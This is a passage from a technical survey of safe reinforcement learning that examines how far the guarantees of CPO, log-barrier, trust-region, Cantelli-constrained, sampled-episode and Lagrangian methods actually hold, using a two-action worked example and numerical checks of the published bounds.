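With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound permits an excess of 140. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost can be at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing. To reduce the excess to 1 with the same ε, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 20,000 times smaller.

The same paper contains a stricter update, which adds the error bound to the predicted cost:

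C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + M √D ≤ d,  with  M = √2 γ ε / (1 − γ)²

If the averages are exact and ε is large enough to cover every candidate policy, a learner that starts feasible stays feasible. But the extra term forces very small steps when γ is close to 1 (M is about 1,400 in the numerical example), so Achiam and colleagues replaced it with a trust region. The extra term also grows in proportion to the step size, whereas the corresponding term in the smoothness inequality grows with the square of the step size. A learner on the boundary may therefore be unable to move, since even a tiny step must lower the predicted cost by more than M√D.

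CPO's trust-region update does not guarantee that a policy, once feasible, will satisfy the constraints throughout training, although *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) credits CPO with this guarantee. The stricter update does provide it.

The practical algorithm weakens the guarantee further. It approximates the reward and cost as linear in the parameters and the divergence as quadratic, so it ignores the curvature of the constraint boundary. It also estimates the advantages and the current cost from sampled episodes. A line search then shortens the step until the surrogate constraint holds, but it checks the constraint using only these estimates. If no step within the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint, the algorithm takes a recovery step that lowers cost without regard to reward. The overshoot bound does not cover recovery steps, because its proof assumes that the new policy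 satisfies the surrogate constraint.

To compensate, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin by raising the cost of states that a learned model predicts will lead to danger. In their robot simulations, this margin offset nearly all of the remaining violation, though the theorem would have allowed a much larger one.

### The log barrier and its central path

CPO's cost constraint has no effect until a step would cross it. A barrier method discourages the learner from approaching the boundary in the first place. It maximises

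R(θ) + η log(d − C(θ)),  with η > 0

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, and the barrier weight η sets how close the cost can get before this matters. In the two-action example, the objective is p + η log(0.4 − p). Its slope is 1 − η/(0.4 − p), which is zero at p = 0.4 − η. With η = 0.01, the learner should settle at p = 0.39.

The central path is the curve of these solutions as η shrinks to zero. In the example, it runs from p = 0 at η = 0.4 towards the constrained optimum at p = 0.4, and every point with η > 0 is strictly feasible. Along the path, η/(d − C) acts as a Lagrange multiplier. In the example it equals 1 at every solution, which is the correct value for the cost constraint.

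Liu and colleagues introduced the barrier to constrained reinforcement learning with interior-point policy optimisation. They add the logarithm, with weight 1/t, to the objective of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method that needs only first derivatives. Their theorem bounds the loss from using the barrier by m/t, where m is the number of constraints. In the example, the loss is exactly η. They assume in their proof that a point where the gradient is zero is the best point of the Lagrangian. This is correct for a convex problem, such as a CMDP written in occupancy measures, but not in general for the parameters of a network.

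Even where the theorem holds, it covers the solution of the barrier problem, not the policies produced along the way. The barrier prevents a continuous flow from crossing the boundary. *CSPO* (2026) describes it as doing the same for iterates, but a finite step can jump over it. At p = 0.3 with η = 0.01, the slope is 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9. A step size of 0.2 moves p by 0.18, to 0.48, well over the budget. The logarithm is undefined there, so the objective cannot guide the learner back.

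A smaller fixed step size helps only up to a point. With η = 0.01, the curvature of the barrier, η/(0.4 − p)², is 1 at p = 0.3 but 100 at the solution p = 0.39. Gradient ascent settles at that solution only if the step size is below 2/100 = 0.02. For η = 0.001, the limit falls to 0.002. The curvature grows without bound towards the boundary, so no single smoothness constant covers the whole interior. A safe step size therefore has to shrink with the spare budget, and the log-barrier methods that learn from samples use this fact.

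### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, put the barrier into the measure of distance between policies and leave the objective alone. Their method, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), limits

D(π, πₖ) + β D_φ(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

where β sets the strength of the barrier. If φ(x) = −log x, and r is the new policy's spare budget divided by the old one's, then

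D_φ = r − 1 − log r

This is zero if the spare budget is unchanged and tends to infinity as the new policy approaches the boundary. Any trust region with a finite δ therefore lies inside the feasible set.

With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one C-TRPO update can use at most about 13 per cent of the spare budget. From p = 0.3 in the two-action example, C-TRPO moves to 0.313, while CPO would move to 0.366. Because C-TRPO's barrier moves with the current policy, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the limit of p = 0.4. The log-barrier objective with η = 0.01 has its optimum at 0.39, however long training lasts.

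An exact version of this update would never violate the constraint after a safe start, but Milosevic and colleagues point out that nobody can compute it. It needs the true cost of each candidate policy, and the learner has data only from the current one. C-TRPO therefore predicts the candidate's cost from the advantage, as CPO does, and has the same error. The bound on that error is also the same, except that δ − βD_φ replaces δ. If the barrier term takes up half of δ, the permitted excess in the numerical example falls from 140 to 99, which is still useless when the total cost cannot exceed 100.

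The stronger theorems concern the limit of infinitely small updates, where the method becomes a flow. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the feasible set is forward invariant under this flow, meaning that a policy that starts within the constraints stays within them, and that reward converges to the constrained maximum. This convergence result is stronger than that of Mestres and colleagues, who prove that the robust safe gradient flow converges to KKT points. The proof works by translating the flow into occupancy measures, where the problem is a linear programme and every local optimum is global.

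The translation requires finitely many states and actions, exact gradients, and a policy class that can represent every policy and change it in any direction. A softmax with a separate parameter for each state–action pair meets the last requirement, but a network with far fewer parameters generally does not.

In the two-action example with the log barrier, the gap between p and 0.4 shrinks roughly as β/t, where t is how long the flow has run. The flow thus stays close to the central path, like a barrier method that lowers its weight η in proportion to 1/t.

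The theorems require the barrier function φ to be convex and its derivative φ′(x) to tend to plus infinity as x falls to zero. No function can satisfy both conditions, and the limit should be minus infinity, as it is for −log x. The experiments used φ(x) = x log x, which meets the corrected condition but weakens the barrier in the computable update, because D_φ at the boundary equals the spare budget before the update instead of infinity. At p = 0.395, with β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update could use practically all of the remaining 0.005, so the trust region no longer keeps the learner away from the boundary.

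Milosevic and colleagues infer from the flow that C-TRPO never leaves the feasible set if δ is small enough and the advantage estimates are accurate enough, but they do not quantify either condition. Their evidence for the practical algorithm is experimental. Over eight simulated tasks, its strong violation was lower than CPO's, and on the task where they added noise to the cost estimates, violation rose with the noise. After leaving the feasible set, the algorithm follows a recovery rule, minimising cost until the cost falls to 80 per cent of the limit. This rule does not explain the whole improvement, because CPO with the rule still violated more than C-TRPO without it.

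### A penalty that imitates the barrier

C-TRPO's distance is undefined once the policy is infeasible, and its updates are expensive for large networks. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, address both problems with an algorithm called C3PO. They observe that, for an update that raises cost, a limit on D_φ is equivalent to a limit on the fraction w of the spare budget that the update may use. C3PO subtracts a penalty from the surrogate reward when the predicted increase in cost exceeds this allowance:

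κ max(0, E[A_C(s, a)] − w b)

Here b is the spare budget d − C(πₖ), scaled so that the average advantage directly predicts the change in cost. If the current policy is infeasible, b is negative, and the algorithm uses b instead of wb so that any predicted violation incurs the penalty.

The experiments used w = 0.05, which corresponds to a limit of about 0.0013 on D_φ. If the learner solves each update exactly in the two-action example, p goes from 0.3 to 0.305, and the gap to the budget shrinks by 5 per cent per update. The moving-balls update guarantees the same geometric approach to the boundary.

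The two theoretical results compare the penalty with the constraint it replaces. If κ is large enough, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one, and a suitable w reproduces the barrier's limit for updates that do not lower cost. The main theorem allows κ to equal the constraint's multiplier, but the proof in the appendix requires κ to be strictly larger. In the two-action example, the multiplier is 1, and at κ = 1 the reward gained from any p above 0.305 exactly cancels the penalty, so p = 1 also solves the penalised problem.

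Neither result shows that the true cost stays within the budget, since both concern the surrogate problem and assume an exact solution. The implementation instead takes PPO-style gradient steps on estimated advantages. Milosevic and colleagues claim strict feasibility during training, but their evidence is experimental, and mean final costs on two of the eight tasks were 53.4 and 37.9, above the limit of 25. They leave theoretical guarantees for the algorithm to future work.

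### From expected cost to the chance of exceeding a limit

All these methods constrain expected cost, which leaves room for rare but very costly episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to a constraint on the probability that an episode's total cost Z exceeds a limit ℓ:

Pr(Z > ℓ) ≤ ρ

One could treat this as an ordinary CMDP by charging a cost of 1 for each episode that exceeds the limit. But when ρ is 0.01, a batch of 100 episodes contains only about one such episode, so the estimates become unstable. Tangri and Calliess instead use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of Z. It ensures that the constraint holds whenever

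μ + σ √(1/ρ − 1) ≤ ℓ

For ρ = 0.05, the mean must be at least 4.36 standard deviations below the limit. Only 1.64 would be enough for a normal distribution, but Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with finite variance, and no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter.

This generality can greatly reduce reward. In the two-action example with ℓ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, an episode exceeds the limit exactly when the learner takes the risky action, so p = 0.1 would be acceptable. The Cantelli condition allows p to be at most 0.017. Raising ℓ to 0.99 does not change which episodes exceed the limit, yet the largest permitted p rises to 0.098.

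To estimate the variance of the total cost Z with CPO's method, the algorithm must express Z² as a sum of costs over time steps. Without discounting, each step contributes c² + 2yc, where c is the current cost and y is the total before that step. The algorithm includes y in the state so that this contribution depends only on the current state and action. It then uses advantages to predict both the mean of Z (μ) and the mean of Z², and can use these predictions to constrain a trust-region update as CPO does.

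Tangri and Calliess prove two worst-case bounds for this update. The first, on the mean, is the same as CPO's and has the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The second limits how far (1/ρ − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² can exceed zero, the maximum allowed by the squared form of the Cantelli condition. This bound has an additional factor of 1/ρ, so it becomes looser as the designer lowers the allowed failure probability ρ.

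With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.05 and a largest expected cost advantage of 0.1, the bound is at least 56,000. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the squared form cannot exceed 47,500, so the proof again rules out nothing at ordinary settings. The evidence for the algorithm comes from tests in three simulated environments. Like the analysis of CPO, the theorem assumes exact advantages and expected costs and ignores the error in estimating them from episodes.

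## Proofs for updates estimated from sampled episodes

A learner that estimates its expected cost from a finite batch of episodes can mistake an unsafe update for a safe one if the batch is unrepresentative. A proof can therefore show only that the next policy is feasible with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses δ, and a smaller δ requires more episodes. The failure probabilities add up over training. If each update fails with probability at most 0.001, the bound on the chance of any failure reaches 1 after 1,000 updates and no longer guarantees anything.

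Mestres and colleagues turned the moving-balls update into a learning algorithm called RL-SGF, which estimates everything from fresh episodes. Its successor, RSGF-RL, can also reuse episodes from earlier policies.

### Estimating the cost and its gradient

RL-SGF runs N episodes under the current policy and uses their average discounted cost as V̂, its estimate of the constraint residual V. The per-step cost already includes the budget, so the constraint is V ≤ 0 and a single step can have a negative cost. For the gradient, the algorithm averages the following sum over the episodes:

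Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) (Dₜ − b(sₜ))

Here Dₜ is the discounted cost from step t onwards, and b is a baseline that can reduce the variance. Both estimates are correct on average.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, limits how far a single estimate can stray. If no step costs more than B in absolute value and φ = B(1 + γ + … + γᵀ), then

Pr(|V̂ − V| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−N ε² / (2φ²))

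For B = 1, γ = 0.99 and episodes of 100 steps, φ is about 63. Estimating the cost to within 1 unit with 99 per cent confidence then takes about 43,000 episodes. If costs lie between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1, a quarter as many episodes are enough. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of episodes needed.

The gradient is much harder to estimate, because its error bound also grows with the number of parameters. For a softmax policy with 100 parameters and no baseline, the bound in Mestres and colleagues' off-policy paper requires about 14 billion episodes for the same accuracy and confidence. The true error is usually far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the proof has to rely on the bound.

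### When a sampled update is safe

Let e₁ be the error in the estimated cost and e₂ the length of the error in its estimated gradient. Adding both errors to the earlier chain of inequalities for the moving-balls update gives

V(θ + Δ) ≤ (1 − αh) V̂ − ½ (1/h − L) ‖Δ‖² + e₁ + e₂ ‖Δ‖

The first two terms are the slack that the update leaves. One is the spare budget it does not use, and the other is the part of its allowance for curvature that it does not need. When V̂ ≤ 0, the next policy is therefore feasible if neither error exceeds

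M = [ (1 − αh) |V̂| + ½ (1/h − L) ‖Δ‖² ] / (1 + ‖Δ‖)

Setting ε = M in the two concentration bounds gives the required number of episodes. Each estimate then fails with probability at most δ, so the next policy is feasible with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

In the two-action example, take α = 0.05 and h = 10 as before, and suppose the estimates happen to be exact. At p = 0.3, M is about 0.041, and 2,600 episodes are enough to certify the update with 99 per cent confidence. Five updates later, p is 0.397, and the next update requires 1.7 million episodes. At a KKT point on the boundary, M is zero and no finite number is enough. The best policy lies on the boundary whenever the budget binds, so the number of episodes needed grows without limit as the learner approaches that policy.

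M depends on the estimates, so the learner can check the condition only after collecting its episodes. If the batch is too small, Mestres and colleagues suggest collecting more episodes and checking again. But the concentration bound covers only a single batch of fixed size. A learner that checks repeatedly has to divide δ among the checks, because the bound could fail at each one.

The same inequality also applies to recovery from a constraint violation. If V̂ is positive, −V̂ replaces |V̂| in M, and one update restores feasibility with high probability as long as M is still positive. With h = 0.1, L = 5, αh = 0.5 and a step of length 0.1, this holds for estimated violations below 0.05. The theorem does not guarantee recovery in one update from larger violations.

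For K updates and q budgets, Mestres and colleagues add the failure probabilities and obtain a probability of at least 1 − 2qKδ that every policy is feasible. Reaching 99 per cent over 1,500 updates with one budget requires a δ of about 3 in a million. The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so the 43,000 episodes of the earlier calculation become about 107,000 per update. The whole run still needs 160 million episodes, not counting those for the gradient.

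### Reusing old episodes

RSGF-RL reduces the need for new episodes with importance sampling. To reuse an episode from an older policy ζ, it multiplies the episode's cost by

∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / ζ(aₜ | sₜ)

which gives more weight to episodes that the current policy would produce more often. The correction keeps the average right but can make single episodes count enormously. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 11 actions, the episode counts 2,048 times.

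The proof assumes that every policy gives every action a probability above some ν > 0, so the product is at most 1/ν^(T+1). For ν = 0.1 and T = 10, this bound is 10¹¹. The number of episodes needed scales with the square of the bound, so a batch of only old episodes would have to be 10²² times as large as a fresh one. Under this bound, adding old episodes to a fresh batch can weaken the guarantee. The assumption also prevents policies from ruling out any action, and with ten actions it requires ν to be below 0.1.

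A second bound is more useful when the policies are close together. If log π changes by at most L̃ times the distance moved in parameter space, the product is at most exp((T + 1) L̃ ‖θ − θ′‖), where θ and θ′ are the parameters of the new and old policies. With L̃ = 1 and T = 10, this bound is about 1.12 when the parameters are 0.01 apart and about 60,000 when they are 1 apart.

Neither bound fully covers the algorithm, because both assume that the current policy was fixed before the episodes were sampled. A learner breaks this assumption if it reuses the episodes from which it computed its current policy. A batch that made a bad update look safe can then make the resulting policy look safe too.

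### Convergence to KKT points

For RL-SGF, Mestres and colleagues prove that at least one policy in a long enough run comes close to a KKT point, and that larger batches bring it closer. The result for RSGF-RL is stronger, because its parameters converge with probability one to the set of KKT points within the ball ‖θ‖² ≤ C that the algorithm imposes.

The proof uses stochastic approximation, a theory that compares a noisy sequence of shrinking steps with a continuous flow, in this case the robust safe gradient flow, whose bounded trajectories converge to KKT points. The step sizes must tend to zero while their sum diverges, as with a step size of 1/i at update i. The quadratic programme must have a solution at every update, and the constraint qualifications must hold throughout the ball, including its infeasible part. The error in the estimated update must also tend to zero, and a fixed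 number of episodes per update does not guarantee this. If each update uses fresh episodes, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a batch size growing faster than the logarithm of the update number is sufficient.

This theorem gives no rate, but a separate one bounds the number of updates until the expected squared speed of the estimated flow first falls below ε. The bound has the form (κ/(ε − σ))², where κ is a constant and σ reflects the noise in the gradient estimates. With a fixed batch size, it applies only when ε is greater than σ.

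### Navigation and cart-pole tests

Mestres and colleagues repeated their point-robot test with different batch sizes. With 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4 per cent of policies exceeded the budget, and with 400 none did. They suggest that their bounds may be conservative for this task, and a rough calculation supports this. A collision-free episode has a total cost of at least −0.32, so the spare budget can never exceed 0.32. Under Hoeffding's bound, estimating the cost to within that amount at 99 per cent confidence would take over 100,000 episodes. But the violation counts come from the same small batches, and 10 episodes can easily miss a rare collision.

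Mestres and colleagues tested RSGF-RL on a similar navigation task, with obstacles laid out like a simple floor plan, and on a cart-pole task in which the cart must balance a pole without hitting a wall. For navigation, RSGF-RL collected 100 episodes per update and reused the 100 from the previous update. For the cart-pole, it collected 30 episodes and split them into two batches for two updates. RSGF-RL earned more reward than Constrained Policy Optimization on both tasks, averaged over five runs, and stayed within the budget after a safe start.

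Reusing episodes helped only when the experimenters clipped the importance weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. Without clipping, the navigation learner that reused episodes did about as well as the version that used only fresh ones. Clipping biases the estimates, so the proofs do not cover the version that performed best.

### A log barrier with sampled gradients

A log barrier leaves more room for error, provided that no step crosses it. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) prevented such steps by tying the step size to the current spare budget. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes that method and adapts it to human judgements.

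Let m be the spare budget, g the rate at which cost changes along the proposed direction, and L the smoothness constant of the cost. The method limits the length of the step to

s = m / (√(L m) + 2g)

By the smoothness inequality, one update raises cost by at most g s + (L/2) s², which is at most m/2, or half the spare budget. In the two-action example, the limit on the change in θ is 0.19 at p = 0.3 and 0.02 at p = 0.39, so reducing the spare budget to a tenth reduces the allowed step to about a tenth. A second limit keeps the step short enough for the barrier objective to rise.

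Halving the spare budget again and again could still bring it arbitrarily close to zero. To exclude this, Ni and Kamgarpour assume an extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition. Near the boundary, some direction must increase every small spare budget at a rate of at least ℓ. The barrier then pushes the policy back before the spare budget falls below cη, where η is the barrier weight and

c = (3/2) (ℓ / (18 q G))^q

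for q budgets and a largest slope G. Even if ℓ equals G, its highest permitted value, c is 0.083 for one budget and about 0.00001 for three.

The method must start from a policy known to be strictly feasible. It then gets within roughly ε of the optimal reward after a number of episodes proportional to ε⁻⁶, ignoring logarithms, so halving ε requires 64 times as many episodes. In the version by Chen and colleagues, which has the same leading rate, the sixth power comes from about ε⁻² updates with ε⁻⁴ episodes each. The barrier's gradient, η∇C/m, has the spare budget m in its denominator, and m can be as small as a multiple of η. An error in m can therefore cause an error in the gradient that is larger by a factor of order 1/η. Since η is proportional to ε, the learner must estimate m to within about ε².

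This theorem guarantees near-optimal reward, whereas RSGF-RL's proof guarantees only a KKT point. It depends on two further assumptions about the policy class. First, the class must represent the relevant advantages almost exactly, because the theorem multiplies any misfit by about q/c, or roughly 300,000 for three budgets. Second, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, must stay above a positive constant. A softmax policy violates this condition over its full parameter space. In the two-action example with one parameter per action, the eigenvalue is 2p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. The proof needs the condition only at the policies the learner visits, but the theorem does not rule out nearly deterministic ones.

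### Learning from human judgements

When people train a language model through feedback, the learner receives neither rewards nor costs. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, judges say whether one response is more helpful than another, whether it is more harmless, and whether a single response is harmless enough. A known link function turns the difference between two hidden scores into the probability of an answer. With the common Bradley–Terry link, a difference of 1 means that about 73 per cent of judges prefer the higher-scoring response. The algorithm inverts the link to recover the scores from how often judges give each answer.

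To estimate a gradient, the algorithm changes the parameters by a small amount μ in a random direction, has judges compare responses from the original and changed policies, and averages the results over many directions. This is a zeroth-order method, which uses function values but not derivatives. Both policies in a pair use the same random seed, so their responses are identical until they first choose different words, which greatly reduces the noise.

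The exploration policies also produce responses that people read, so they must be feasible too. The proof ensures this by limiting μ to at most cη/(2G). Every policy in the main sequence has a spare budget of at least cη, and a move of length μ uses at most Gμ ≤ cη/2 of it, so every exploration policy keeps at least cη/2. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers only the main sequence.

All of this holds if the estimates are accurate enough. The algorithm forms 2q + 1 estimates at each update, and the probability that at least one is not accurate enough is at most δ. Over T updates, the probability of any such failure is therefore at most Tδ.

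In a test with six states and three harmlessness requirements, Chen and colleagues set δ = 0.05 and ran 2,000 updates, so Tδ is 100 and the theorem guarantees nothing about the run. Their formulas also require on the order of 10³⁹ trajectories per update to estimate the spare budgets, even with the most favourable ℓ, but the test used at most 2,048. Still, no policy in ten runs violated a requirement, and the smallest spare budget among the exploration policies was 0.048. But reward ended 0.58 to 0.93 below the optimum of 5.31. A Lagrangian method came within 0.08 to 0.18 of the optimum, but about two thirds of its policies were infeasible.

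They also used simulated judges to train eight parameters attached to a frozen three-billion-parameter language model. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 over 300 updates, and the smallest estimated spare budget was 0.025. That is less than its standard error of about 0.05, so that policy may have slightly exceeded the budget. At each update, they checked only the average for the exploration policies.

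The number of parameters n is only eight because the total number of trajectories grows with n. That total is of order ε⁻⁶ + n³ε⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues call the leading term dimension-free, but it dominates only when ε is below 1/n³, which is about 0.002 even for n = 8.

### Constants the user must supply

| Constant | What it determines | Softmax policy with a parameter per state and action | Neural network |
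|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cost per step, γ and episode length | error in the estimated cost | known from the task | known from the task |
| Bounds on the derivatives of log π | error in the gradient and the smoothness constant | computable | finite only if the weights are bounded |
| Smallest action probability ν | value of old episodes | the designer must enforce it | the designer must enforce it |
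| Smallest rate of recovery ℓ | floor on the spare budget and size of exploration | depends on the unknown cost gradient | depends on the unknown cost gradient |

The network's weights must be bounded because its derivatives can otherwise grow without limit. For example, if a two-layer network outputs w₂w₁x, its derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂x, which grows with w₂. RSGF-RL restricts the weights to a ball, which makes the constants finite, but in a deep network the resulting bounds multiply from layer to layer.

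Computable constants can also be too large to use. The appendix to Mestres and colleagues' paper gives a formula for the smoothness constant, but it omits a factor of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) from one term. With γ = 0.98 and T = 50, as in the navigation task, and all other bounds set to 1, the published formula gives about 3,400 and the corrected one about 44,000. With the corrected constant, the theorem requires a step size below 0.00003, but the test used 0.1.

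Chen and colleagues based the constant on measurements rather than the formula in their own lemma. In the six-state test, the largest curvature along their runs was at most 0.1, so they set the constant to 0.5. The formula gives at least 89. They also replaced the theoretical error bounds with standard errors from the data. These changes make the algorithm usable, but the curvature could be higher at policies the learner has not yet visited.

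## Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods that oscillate at the boundary

Safe updates, trust regions and barriers restrict each step before the learner takes it. Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, leave the step unrestricted and penalize unsafe behavior in the objective. A multiplier sets the weight of the penalty, rising while the policy exceeds the safety limit and falling while it is under. These methods need no safe starting policy, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out the policy update, so they are easy to implement. But the multiplier responds only to policies the learner has already tried, and this delay can make the policy swing back and forth across the limit.

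### Why the policy and the multiplier circle the solution

In the two-action example, the Lagrangian is (1 − λ) p + 0.4 λ. A simultaneous gradient step of size η changes both variables:

p ← p + η (1 − λ)  and  λ ← λ + η (p − 0.4)

The solution is p = 0.4 and λ = 1, and a learner that starts exactly there stays there. If it starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the policy is over budget, so the multiplier λ rises above 1 and p begins to fall. The multiplier keeps rising until p gets back to 0.4, so it is at its highest at that point. It then comes down, but p keeps falling until λ is back to 1, and by then p is well below the budget.

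Writing x = p − 0.4 and y = λ − 1, the squared distance from the solution after one step is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the pair circles the solution about once every 63 updates, and a distance of 0.1 grows to about 0.16 in 100 updates. The growth stops only when p reaches the end of its range, after which p swings between 0 and roughly 0.87 indefinitely. A smaller η slows the growth. Updating p first and then using the new p to update λ removes the growth, but the pair still circles the solution.

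Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed the same behaviour in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, using a nearly identical problem that limits the probability of the risky action to at most 0.3. A standard Lagrangian method kept oscillating in a run of 1,000 updates.

### What a proof about the average covers

Adding up the multiplier's updates over K steps gives

(1/K) Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d) = (λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK)

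Clipping the multiplier at zero can only make the left-hand side smaller. So if the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation goes to zero as K grows, even if the individual policies oscillate widely.

The first 100 policies of the run that starts at p = 0.5 have an average p of 0.3915, which is within the budget. But 47 of those policies exceed the budget, and a learner stopped after 64 updates would deploy a policy with p = 0.537.

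The proof does cover the mixture policy. If the user draws a new past policy at random before every episode, the expected cost is 0.3915. If the user draws once and keeps that policy, they have a 47 per cent chance of deploying one that is always over budget. Lu and colleagues add that the learner has to store every past policy, which takes a lot of memory when each one is a neural network.

Averaging the occupancy measures would give a single policy with the same expected cost, here p = 0.3915, but these measures are rarely available for large problems.

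### PID control and optimistic updates

In control engineering terms, a multiplier that accumulates past violations is an integral controller, a type known to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) therefore used a PID controller, which adds a term proportional to the present violation and a term for how fast the cost is changing.

If the penalty weight in the two-action example is λ plus a proportional term, the current value of p − 0.4, then the pair (p, λ) spirals in towards the solution. With η = 0.1 as before, its distance from the solution falls to about a hundredth of its initial size in 100 updates.

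Damping does not prevent the initial overshoot. Suppose training starts at p = 0 with a multiplier of zero. While cost is below budget, the accumulated term stays at zero and the proportional term is negative, so only the derivative term can slow p. With gain k, it reduces the speed of p to 1/(1 + k) at the boundary. It cannot stop p, because it vanishes when p stops moving, so the policy crosses 0.4 whatever the gains.

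Optimistic methods update each variable using a prediction of where the other will move. The learner first predicts where the latest gradients would take p and λ, then updates both from their original position using the gradients at the predicted point. In the example with η = 0.1, a distance of 0.1 from the solution shrinks to about 0.06 in 100 updates, whereas plain gradient steps would increase it to 0.16. The pair still circles the solution, so p still crosses the boundary about every 31 updates, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

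ReLOAD (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to CMDPs. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the number of updates after which the policy is close to feasible. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a different optimistic method, the squared distance to the set of solutions shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every update. The proof assumes that all optimal policies have the same state-visitation frequencies and that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

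The proof allows the fixed factor to be extremely close to 1, so the guaranteed convergence can be very slow. For a problem with 10 states, two actions, γ = 0.9, a uniformly random starting state and the largest possible Slater gap, the bound guarantees that the squared distance halves only after about 7 × 10¹⁷ updates. This figure sets to 1 a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

Ding and colleagues compared four methods on a simulated problem. The standard Lagrangian method oscillated and ended with an infeasible policy. Their optimistic method hardly oscillated and earned the most reward. The PID method was just as steady but earned far less reward. All four used the same step size, so the result does not show how well a tuned PID controller would perform. Benchmark studies of multiplier tuning address that question more directly.

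### The bias of regularisation

Regularisation damps the oscillation by adding a small penalty for large values of p and λ. With quadratic penalties of weight τ, the Lagrangian becomes

p − λ (p − 0.4) − (τ/2) p² + (τ/2) λ²

The policy maximises this expression and the multiplier minimises it, so λ² has a plus sign. The two variables stop moving when

1 − λ − τp = 0  and  p − 0.4 = τλ

For τ = 0.05, the solution is λ ≈ 0.978 and p ≈ 0.449. The learner converges, but to a policy that exceeds the budget by 0.049. The penalty on the multiplier causes this error because it pulls λ towards zero at every update, and only a constant violation can keep λ positive.

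The step size also has to be small enough. Each update now multiplies the distance from the resting point by √((1 − ητ)² + η²), which is below 1 only if η is less than about 2τ. At τ = 0.05, a step size of 0.1 is just over this limit, so the pair drifts outwards very slowly. The distance shrinks fastest at η ≈ 0.05, and even then it takes about 550 updates to halve. That time grows with 1/τ², so reducing the bias tenfold makes the learner about 100 times slower.

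Tightening the budget corrects the bias. With a margin of 0.049, the learner trains against a budget of 0.351 and converges to p = 0.4. Some policies along the way are still infeasible, because they spiral toward this point and cross the boundary. With a margin of 0.06, the learner converges to p = 0.389, and a run that starts 0.1 away from that point with η = 0.05 stays within the budget after about 1,800 updates.

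Ding and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a method that regularises the policy with entropy, a measure of its randomness, and the multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Without a margin, the reward shortfall and the violation both stay at or below ε after on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. When ε is small enough, a suitable margin makes every policy after that point strictly compliant and keeps the reward shortfall within ε.

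Of the guarantees for Lagrangian methods, this one comes closest to ensuring that a safe learner stays safe, because every policy is feasible from some update onwards. But there is no way to tell when training has reached that update, since its number depends on unknown constants. Before then, an infeasible policy may still follow a feasible one. The theorem also assumes exact values and gradients.

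### Searching over prices alone

Even the correct price of 1 does not single out a policy in the two-action example. Entropy regularisation removes this ambiguity. With weight τ, the best response to a price λ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ))

With entropy regularization, each Lagrange multiplier has exactly one best policy, so the learner can search over multipliers alone. In this approach, called dual descent, an inner loop finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and an outer loop then adjusts the multiplier according to that policy's constraint cost. Entropy by itself does not bias the constraint. For example, with τ = 0.01, a multiplier of 1.004 produces p = 0.4 exactly.

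However, the policy is very sensitive to the Lagrange multiplier. If the multiplier is too low by 0.01, p jumps from 0.40 to 0.64. A larger τ would make the policy less sensitive, but the added entropy would reduce reward more in problems with several states. The learner therefore needs a small τ and a very accurate multiplier, which is one reason these methods can need so many updates.

Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022) proved that the policy from an accelerated form of dual descent comes within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε² policy-gradient evaluations. Their proof assumes coverage, meaning that episodes have a positive probability of starting in each state. Many tasks violate this assumption, such as one where a delivery robot always leaves from the same depot. The two-state process used earlier to show that the feasible set is not convex also violates it, because its episodes never begin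 in the second state.

A designer cannot satisfy the assumption simply by starting training episodes in random states, because that changes the problem being solved. The budget applies to the expected cost from the real starting distribution, and as Ding and colleagues point out, the best constrained policy depends on that distribution.

Lu and colleagues removed the coverage assumption and then the inner loop. They observed that the best policy changes little when the price changes little, so a policy that was close to the best response before a price change is still close afterwards. A single policy update is then enough to keep up. If L is the largest difference between the logarithms of the current and best action probabilities, one update gives

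L(next) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · (L + drift)²

where the drift is a bound on how far the price change moves the best response. Squaring makes a small error much smaller, but it makes a large error larger. For γ = 0.99, the error shrinks only if L plus the drift is around 0.01 or less, so every action probability must already be within about 1 per cent of its target. Lu and colleagues ensure this by solving the problem accurately at the initial price before the price starts to move.

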